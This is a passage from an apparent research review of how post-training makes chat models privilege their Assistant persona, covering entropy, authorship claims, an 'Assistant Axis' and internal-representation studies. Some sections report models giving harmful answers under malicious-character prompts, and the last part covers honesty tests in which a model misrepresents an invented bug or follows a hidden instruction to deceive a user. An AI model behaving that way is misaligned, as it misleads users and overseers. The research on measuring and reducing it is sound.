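Detecting an injected concept is a different ability from predicting one's own text with low entropy, and the two may share no mechanism. But both abilities, along with Nguyen's coin-toss bias, show important changes at the DPO stage in closely related Olmo models. An explanation based only on which tokens count in the loss would not account for any of the three changes.

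In the injection tests, Gemma 3 27B detected concepts most often in the standard chat format. When researchers reversed the roles, so that the user had to report the injection, the model detected them less often but still produced no false alarms. It became unreliable when the speakers were named characters or the exchange was part of a story. This is a mild form of privilege, because the ability works best for the Assistant but isn't exclusive to it.

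### The cascade hypothesis

G. and Lindsey were surprised that supervised fine-tuning and DPO were enough to produce the effect, because both train the model on answers written in advance rather than on text it generates during training.

A small effect might grow through a proposed mechanism called a cascade. Post-training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its replies contain more tokens that it strongly expected. Base models already tend to become more confident after reading expected tokens, so each predictable token would make the following ones more predictable.

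Several experiments support the part of the hypothesis about base models. When the Llama 3.1 70B base model generated text at low temperature, which favours its most likely tokens, its entropy fell as the text went on, but at temperature 1 its entropy stayed roughly flat. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens and let models continue it. In both base and chat models, entropy jumped, then declined again as the models added their own words.

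To measure the effect of a single token, G. and Lindsey added tokens of varying probability to a fixed context and recorded the entropy before and after. The results roughly fit a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here H is the entropy before the token, H′ is the entropy after it, and S is the token's surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability. When the surprise equals its expected value, H, the first term on the right is zero and the entropy changes by the fraction β. The slope a was similar in all conditions. The intercept β was near zero for web text, in both the base and the chat model, but strongly negative in the chat format.

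A negative intercept can have a large effect if it applies repeatedly. With a β of −0.05, twenty tokens of average surprise would reduce entropy to 36% of its starting value. But the chat measurements all come from the start of a reply, so the fit doesn't show that the same intercept applies throughout. Many openings are possible at that point, and the first word rules out most of them, so entropy might fall sharply at first and much less later.

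G. and Lindsey also found patterns in the chat model's activations that track how surprising the latest token was, and showed that these patterns play a causal role. Shifting the activations toward high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and shifting them toward low surprise lowered it. Changing similar patterns for entropy itself had almost no effect, even though researchers could read the entropy from them.

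The cascade can explain the first Olmo step, in which confidence rises under the assistant's marker. It doesn't explain why DPO then extends the advantage to other formats, unless DPO also makes the model's own phrasing more predictable in those formats. The hypothesis also doesn't require a loss mask, since training on both speakers could start the same cascade. G. and Lindsey acknowledge that they can't fully explain how the effect arises in training.

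Yang and colleagues offer a related explanation that gives post-training a smaller role. They had a small chat model supply single words to a large base model wherever the base model's predictions were uncertain. Most of these words came early in the text, and the base model's later predictions became much more concentrated. They hypothesize that post-training mainly steers a model toward openings such as "Sure", which lead into confident patterns the base model already has. The chat template may work similarly, since *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that structured templates reduce the diversity of chat models' answers. On this view, much of the Assistant's confidence comes from pre-training, and post-training determines when it appears.

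### A topic chosen before the reply

Chat models also appear to narrow their choice of topic before they begin a reply. G. and Lindsey sampled fifty answers to each of eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food", from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and its base model. For every prompt, the chat model's answers covered fewer topics than the base model's, and its most common topic came up more often.

When the researchers forced the chat model to begin with a topic other than the one it would have chosen, the rest of its answer had higher entropy. For example, it was less confident after the opening "Haggis is" when the user had asked for any food than when the user had asked about haggis. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the opening made a choice that the model had not yet made.

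G. and Lindsey swapped information between prompts and found that some of this topic information is stored at the user's tokens. Replacing what was stored there could make the model disown an opening it had written, or claim one the researchers had planted.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The words of the answer and the information stored at those words were unchanged, so the model must have returned to the user's tokens when it made the judgement, instead of relying on a verdict formed while writing.

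This explicit judgement also seems separate from the entropy effect. G. and Lindsey split the swap's effect into the part along their entropy and surprise patterns and the rest. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect. So a model can become less confident after an unexpected opening without relying on that drop in confidence when it reports that the opening isn't its own.

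Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) had already reported signs that Claude models make a similar comparison, checking the text against earlier internal activity to distinguish intended from unintended outputs.

The information stored in the user's tokens depends only on the text up to that point, though, so it is identical every time the model answers the same prompt. If the model happens to choose pizza once and noodles the next time, the user's tokens can't store that difference. At most, they could store a tendency to favour certain topics.

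This suggests a test that doesn't need a second prompt. Researchers could sample many answers to "Think of a food" and ask the model after each one whether someone else wrote the opening. If the model compares each answer with a stored favourite, it should attribute its rare answers to someone else more often than its common ones.

### Which texts the Assistant claims

In the follow-up paper, G. asked which texts Llama 3.1 70B Instruct would claim to have written when playing different characters. The method comes from Ackerman and Panickssery, whose 2025 study found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B, but not the base version, could reliably distinguish its own writing from human writing.

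G. used 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of thirty news articles as each persona, under a system prompt such as "You are a pirate". It then read the summaries as each of the 22 personas and as the unmodified Assistant, making 22 generators and 23 evaluators. For each generator-evaluator pair, G. recorded the probability that the model answered "Me" when asked who had written the text.

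On average, a persona claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.78. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. Personas close to the Assistant, such as the professor and the academic, tended to claim one another's work, as did the more colourful characters, but the two groups rarely claimed each other's. The claims weren't always mutual. The pirate claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30.

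For the Assistant's own judgements, G. compared the claim rate with two other quantities. One is the distance between the average activations for the Assistant and for the persona that wrote the text. The other is the entropy gap,

ΔHₚ = H_Asst(textₚ) − Hₚ(textₚ)

which is positive when the model is less confident on persona p's text as the Assistant than as p. Across the 22 personas, the correlations were:

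| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Claim rate and activation distance | −0.88 |
| Claim rate and entropy gap | −0.81 |
| Activation distance and entropy gap | +0.66 |

The Assistant thus tends to claim authorship of texts from personas whose activations resemble its own and whose writing it predicts almost as confidently as they do. The correlations are strong, but all three quantities could reflect how unusual a persona's style is. For example, a pirate's vocabulary would change the activations, raise the Assistant's entropy and make a claim of authorship implausible, even if none of these effects caused the others.

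Low entropy alone doesn't lead the Assistant to claim to have written a text. The model has very low entropy on famous passages it has memorised, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it correctly denies having written them. This study measured entropy as the model read summaries inside a user's message, so its results don't directly extend the finding that entropy is low while the Assistant is speaking.

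### The Assistant as a reference

The more direct argument for privilege concerns the other personas' judgements. One might expect a dragon to decide whether it wrote the pirate's text by comparing how confidently the dragon and the pirate read it. That comparison predicts the claims of Assistant-like evaluators well but fails for distinctive ones. For these, G. found a better predictor:

ΔH_A(g; e) = H_Asst(text_g) − H_e(text_g)

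Here e is the evaluator and g is the persona that wrote the text. The formula compares the dragon's entropy with the Assistant's, even though the Assistant wrote nothing.

G. then tried each of the other 22 personas as the reference in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive evaluators, the Assistant ranked in the top three of the 23 candidates. Random rankings would put it there for about one evaluator in eight. But for Assistant-like evaluators, the Assistant ranked between 15th and 22nd.

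Arithmetic partly explains the poor ranks. Entropy on most texts is similar for the librarian and the Assistant, so subtracting one from the other leaves a small number that is mostly noise. For the Assistant itself, the difference is always zero. These personas may still take the Assistant into account when they judge authorship, but this formula can't detect it.

A similar doubt applies to the good ranks. Some texts are hard for any reader to predict, and a neutral reference corrects for that difficulty. The Assistant may be useful because it is neutral, even if the model never consults it. However, G. reports that none of the other fairly neutral candidates, such as the librarian and the professor, served as well across the distinctive evaluators. Still, the Assistant wasn't always the best reference, and the evaluators aren't independent tests because they share the same model, articles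 and summaries.

G. interprets the pattern as an implicit likelihood-ratio test, in which a persona compares "I wrote this" with "the Assistant wrote this". G. suggests that a system prompt shifts the model's activations away from the Assistant, but that the Assistant remains easy to reach from any persona. The pirate, by contrast, isn't available to a model playing a dragon. G. calls this explanation speculative. When G. predicted the claims of an evaluator left out of the fitting, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with the actual claims, so entropy accounts for only part of the judgement.

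In one set of interventions, G. shifted the activations along a direction associated with entropy and could move the probability of "Me" from about 0.05 to 0.99. But the strongest shifts made the model claim nearly every summary or reject nearly every one, including those written by people. This is causal evidence that the direction affects the tendency to claim authorship, but it doesn't show that personas use the Assistant as their reference.

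Other models may not behave this way. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most of ten models did poorly when asked whether they had written a text, and were close to chance when asked which of the ten had written it. Several, including GPT-5, almost never named themselves. Differences in prompts and tasks may explain some of the disagreement with G.'s results, and newer models may do better. Still, a study of one Llama model can't establish how chat models generally judge authorship.

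The conclusion is also limited because none of the 22 personas was an ordinary user writing after the user's marker, the one character whose words assistant-only loss leaves out. A model told to be a pirate still answers in the assistant's turn, under instructions that the Assistant has learned to follow. The Assistant may be a natural reference for such characters because they are roles it has taken on.

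## How the model represents the Assistant internally

Entropy and claims of authorship mostly measure a model's outputs. Researchers have also looked for representations of the Assistant in the model's activations. Activations can show whether post-training builds mechanisms specific to the Assistant, and whether the model processes a user's message mainly to prepare the reply.

### A direction from other characters to the Assistant

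*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, compares the default Assistant with 275 other roles, such as an analyst, a bard and a ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote five system prompts per role and asked each model the same 240 questions under each prompt. They discarded the answers that didn't express the role and averaged the middle-layer activations over the rest to get one vector for the role. When a model played the role but still called itself an AI, they computed a separate vector from those answers. They computed the default Assistant's vector using the same questions.

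In all three models, the direction along which the role vectors differed most ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to evaluators, analysts and consultants. The roles had similar positions along it across the models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from one end of this direction, compared with at least 27% on each of the next nine directions.

The analysis included both full performances of a role and answers in which the model still calls itself an AI. These differ mainly in how much of the Assistant remains, so the method makes it more likely that a direction measuring closeness to the Assistant will be prominent.

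Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis itself as a simple difference:

v = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation across the fully played roles

Adding a multiple of v to the activations, known as steering, changes the model's behaviour. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen gave its name as Qwen. After being steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in this direction made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a malicious character. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time.

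The models also moved along the axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of four areas, with another language model as the user. The models stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The researchers call this "persona drift", though it was not mainly gradual. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply.

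An ordinary emotional conversation can move the model away from its default, which is evidence against a strong form of stability. But the drift is easy to limit. Lu and colleagues raised any activation along the axis that fell below a minimum set near the Assistant's typical position. This cut harmful answers to the malicious-character prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four ability tests.

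### The same direction in base models

Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training created the axis by looking for it in a base model. They gave the Gemma 2 27B base model the answers that the chat version had written in its various roles, and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The main directions were nearly identical to those in the chat model, which suggests that post-training did not create them.

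That test shows that the base model distinguishes the same texts, but not that it would produce those characters itself. A bard's answers also differ so much in vocabulary from an analyst's that almost any language model would separate them.

The steering test is better evidence. The researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". With steering toward the Assistant, the completions described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. After "I would describe myself as", words like "friendly" and "helpful" became more common. The axis therefore already had a related meaning before post-training, although it was associated with helpful people rather than with an AI.

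Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from these human characters and acquires further associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. On this account, the Assistant's region of persona space existed before post-training, so the loss mask isn't needed to explain why it exists. Post-training selects that region and adds detail to it. An assistant-only loss could do that, but so could a loss on every token, provided that the assistant's replies in the data came from that region.

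Lu and colleagues computed the axis only from text in the assistant's turn, so it provides little evidence about how the model represents the user. Researchers could measure where model-written user turns fall on the axis for both the chat model and its base model. If the Assistant's traits had spread to the user turns, the chat model's should lie closer to the Assistant end than the base model's.

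### Features specific to chat models

Another way to look for dedicated mechanisms is to measure what share of a chat model's features its base model lacks. Marks and colleagues cite a figure of under 1%. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) is about crosscoders, a tool for such comparisons that learns one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has one vector in the base model's activation space and another in the chat model's. If the base model's vector is close to zero, the feature appears to belong only to the chat model.

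A low count makes it unlikely that post-training builds a large separate system for the Assistant, but the tool can distort the count. A shared dictionary favours shared features, because one entry can then help reconstruct both models' activations. Features that the chat model reuses may therefore be easier to find than new ones. The pressure to use few features at a time can cause the opposite error by making a shared feature look specific to one model.

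*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* reports that chat-specific behaviour often concentrates at the chat template's tokens, so the few new features may matter most there. A new feature that responds to the marker for the assistant's turn could activate a set of older, general features for careful, helpful speech. The Assistant would then depend on a dedicated feature, which would be a mild form of mechanistic privilege. This wouldn't require training only on assistant turns, because a model trained on both speakers' words also has to learn what the markers mean.

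Counting features also misses changes in when they activate. A base model and a chat model might both have a feature for danger, but it might activate on a user's careless remark only in the chat model.

### Reading the user's message

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues reported differences of this kind between a production Claude model and its base model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a new technique, the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a ranked list of words it tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

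To build the lens for one layer, the researchers ask how a tiny change in an activation h at position t would change the network's final-layer activations at that position and every later one. They average the answer over many positions in a thousand ordinary texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

The result is a fixed matrix, J. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step, which converts activations to word scores, gives the list. The averaging picks out what an activation tends to make the model say across contexts. The logit lens, which Nguyen used on the coin toss, skips J and applies the last step directly, which works poorly in earlier layers.

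In the paper's main example, a user mentions having taken Tylenol (paracetamol) and says that "all my pain is gone". One version of the message gives the dose as 1,000 mg, which is standard, and the other as 8,000 mg, which is a dangerous overdose. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything:

| Model | After 1,000 mg | After 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
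| Base model | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |
| Chat model | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

The chat model's activations at that word contain the kind of judgement about the dose that the Assistant would give in its reply. The base model's readout contains only the immediate topic.

The researchers used three small sets of prompts to test whether the pattern holds more widely. For each set, they chose words that would indicate a reaction by the Assistant and recorded the highest rank any of them reached during the user's message and during the reply.

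| Situation | Prompts | Words that indicate a reaction |
|---|---|---|
| User mentions a bereavement while asking something practical | 9 | sorry, loss, grief, sympathy |
| User describes a hazard without noticing it | 10 | danger, unsafe, warning, toxic |
| User asks the model to choose something and not reveal it yet | 7 | the answer the model later gives |

During the replies, these words reached the top of the list in both models. During the user's messages, they were at or near the top in the chat model but usually lower in the base model. The two models also wrote similar replies, and in one bereavement example both included "I'm sorry for your loss". The base model can therefore produce the reaction and the lens can detect it there, so the models differ in when the reaction appears.

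The hypothesis behind Gurnee and colleagues' comparison is that post-training might reuse the activations at the user's words for the Assistant's thoughts, because a chat model no longer has to predict the user's next word. This is the attention route by which assistant-only loss could cause resource monopolization. They describe the result, "loosely speaking", as the Assistant's perspective taking over more of the model's workspace, which is their name for the small set of representations that the model can report and reason with.

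A version of the injected-thought test shows that such content can affect the reply. When researchers added the direction for a word such as "lightning" at every token of a user's message, the chat model named the word in most trials. It did not say the word earlier in its reply, so the injection had not simply made the word more likely everywhere.

### Preparation or better reading

The Tylenol result could occur even if the model weren't processing the user's words to prepare a reply. Any attentive reader who knows the safe dose would notice the overdose, even one who never has to answer. Post-training on many medical conversations may have made the model better at detecting such things, but training with a loss on every token, rather than only on assistant turns, could have had the same effect.

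Models also retrieve information before it is clear whether it will be useful. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes this point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited. A model that reads the name Michael Jordan retrieves "basketball" immediately, even if the next few words are unlikely to be about sport. Retrieving facts early helps a model predict any later text, whoever writes it.

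Results on prompts with a withheld answer are harder to explain as better reading, because the message doesn't contain the answer. If the model's eventual choice of animal is already present while it reads the request, it seems to have started on the reply. But the difference between the two models here may instead come from how varied their answers are. G. and Lindsey found that a chat model's answers to open prompts cluster on a few favourites, while a base model's are more varied. Suppose both models store a ranked list of twenty animals at the user's words. If the chat model nearly always names the top animal on its list and the base model draws evenly from all twenty, the base model's answer will have ranked about tenth on average. The chat model would then appear to plan ahead more, even though both had stored the same kind of list.

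The lens also shows only part of what a model represents, because it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. Nanda expects it to miss some concepts and falsely detect others. When his team repeated several of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, the multilingual tests worked but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the set-up had mistakes. He doesn't list the comparison with a base model among the repeated experiments.

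Gurnee and colleagues show that a model can use information that the lens doesn't detect, which limits what one can infer from the base model's readout. When their chat model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers appeared when they asked it how long the line was. The base model might likewise have represented the overdose in a form that the lens doesn't detect. One could test this by training a probe on its activations. If the probe can distinguish a dangerous dose from a safe one, post-training has changed how the model represents the danger more than whether it does.

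The line-width result is also consistent with preparation, because what the model makes available while reading depends on what it will have to answer. In a similar test, the word "past" appeared in the readout of a passage when it followed a question about the time of the events, but not when it followed a request for the next word. The question came first in these tests, so the task was already in the model's context, whereas the safety judgement in the Tylenol message appears before any request.

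Even if the Assistant's reactions dominate the readout, they may do little to reduce the model's capacity to predict user text. The part of an activation that the lens describes accounts for at most 10% of its variance. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Ordinary text continuation, which includes predicting the user's next word, therefore seems to rely largely on processes outside the workspace. The comparison is some evidence that the Assistant occupies more of the workspace, but much weaker evidence that it takes up nearly all of the model's resources.

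Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who reviewed the work for its implications about consciousness, describe the difference as one of point of view. During the user's turn, the base model's workspace represents properties of the user, while the chat model's sometimes represents possible reactions by the Assistant. The evidence supports only "sometimes", because it comes from 26 prompts that the researchers wrote to provoke such reactions. The comparison is also between a base model and a finished chat model, so any effect of the loss mask is mixed with the effects of the data, the selection of replies and every stage of post-training.

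### Traces of the Assistant during roleplay

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 system prompts telling it to play one of forty characters, such as a demon or a poet. With these prompts, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They did not when the prompt identified the model as Claude, and they never ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. This resembles G.'s finding that distinctive personas seem to use the Assistant as a reference, though the two findings come from different models and methods.

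Chat models often attach disclaimers to roleplay, so the lens may be detecting a tendency to write them that the model suppresses here. That would still be a difference between the Assistant and other characters, but a simpler one than a constant comparison with a default self.

A second test is harder to explain by a habit of that kind. The researchers asked the model to choose between outcomes with no agreed answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout right after the forced choice, much more so than in the base model. It was much weaker when the forced opening stated a false fact or misstated someone else's preference. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. The model seems to keep the Assistant's preference active while writing text that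 contradicts it.

This is evidence that the model privileges the assistant persona during the assistant's turn. Researchers could test for the same effect in the user's turn by applying the lens to Nguyen's coin-toss prompts just after the user reports the harmful result. If "BUT" appeared there too, it would suggest that the Assistant's preference is active while the user is speaking, which can't be determined from the output probabilities alone.

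### Training on a later turn

One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows directly that training on assistant text can change the model's activations at earlier words excluded from the loss. They took 10,000 partly completed tasks, added a user question asking the model to pause and reflect, and wrote replies based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. They then fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, computing the loss only on those replies.

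Neither test included a request to reflect. In one, the model has to summarise the progress of an agent that has invented a software bug. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. In the other, a system prompt contains a hidden instruction to deceive the user, and the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had also become more prominent in the readouts before the model began its answer. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's dishonesty score to 0.22, almost back to its starting value, and left the untrained model's score unchanged. For the deception test, the researchers measured the words' prominence across the whole prompt, including the user's question. In that test, removing 63 directions reversed only part of the gain and also made the untrained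 model somewhat more deceptive.

The loss on later replies had therefore changed how the model processed the earlier text, and that change accounted for most of the improvement on the honesty test. This is the best evidence that the attention route can matter in a chat model. The content of the replies still determined what changed. The new words in the readout were about ethics because the reflections were about ethics. It is unknown how much a full-sequence loss would weaken the effect.
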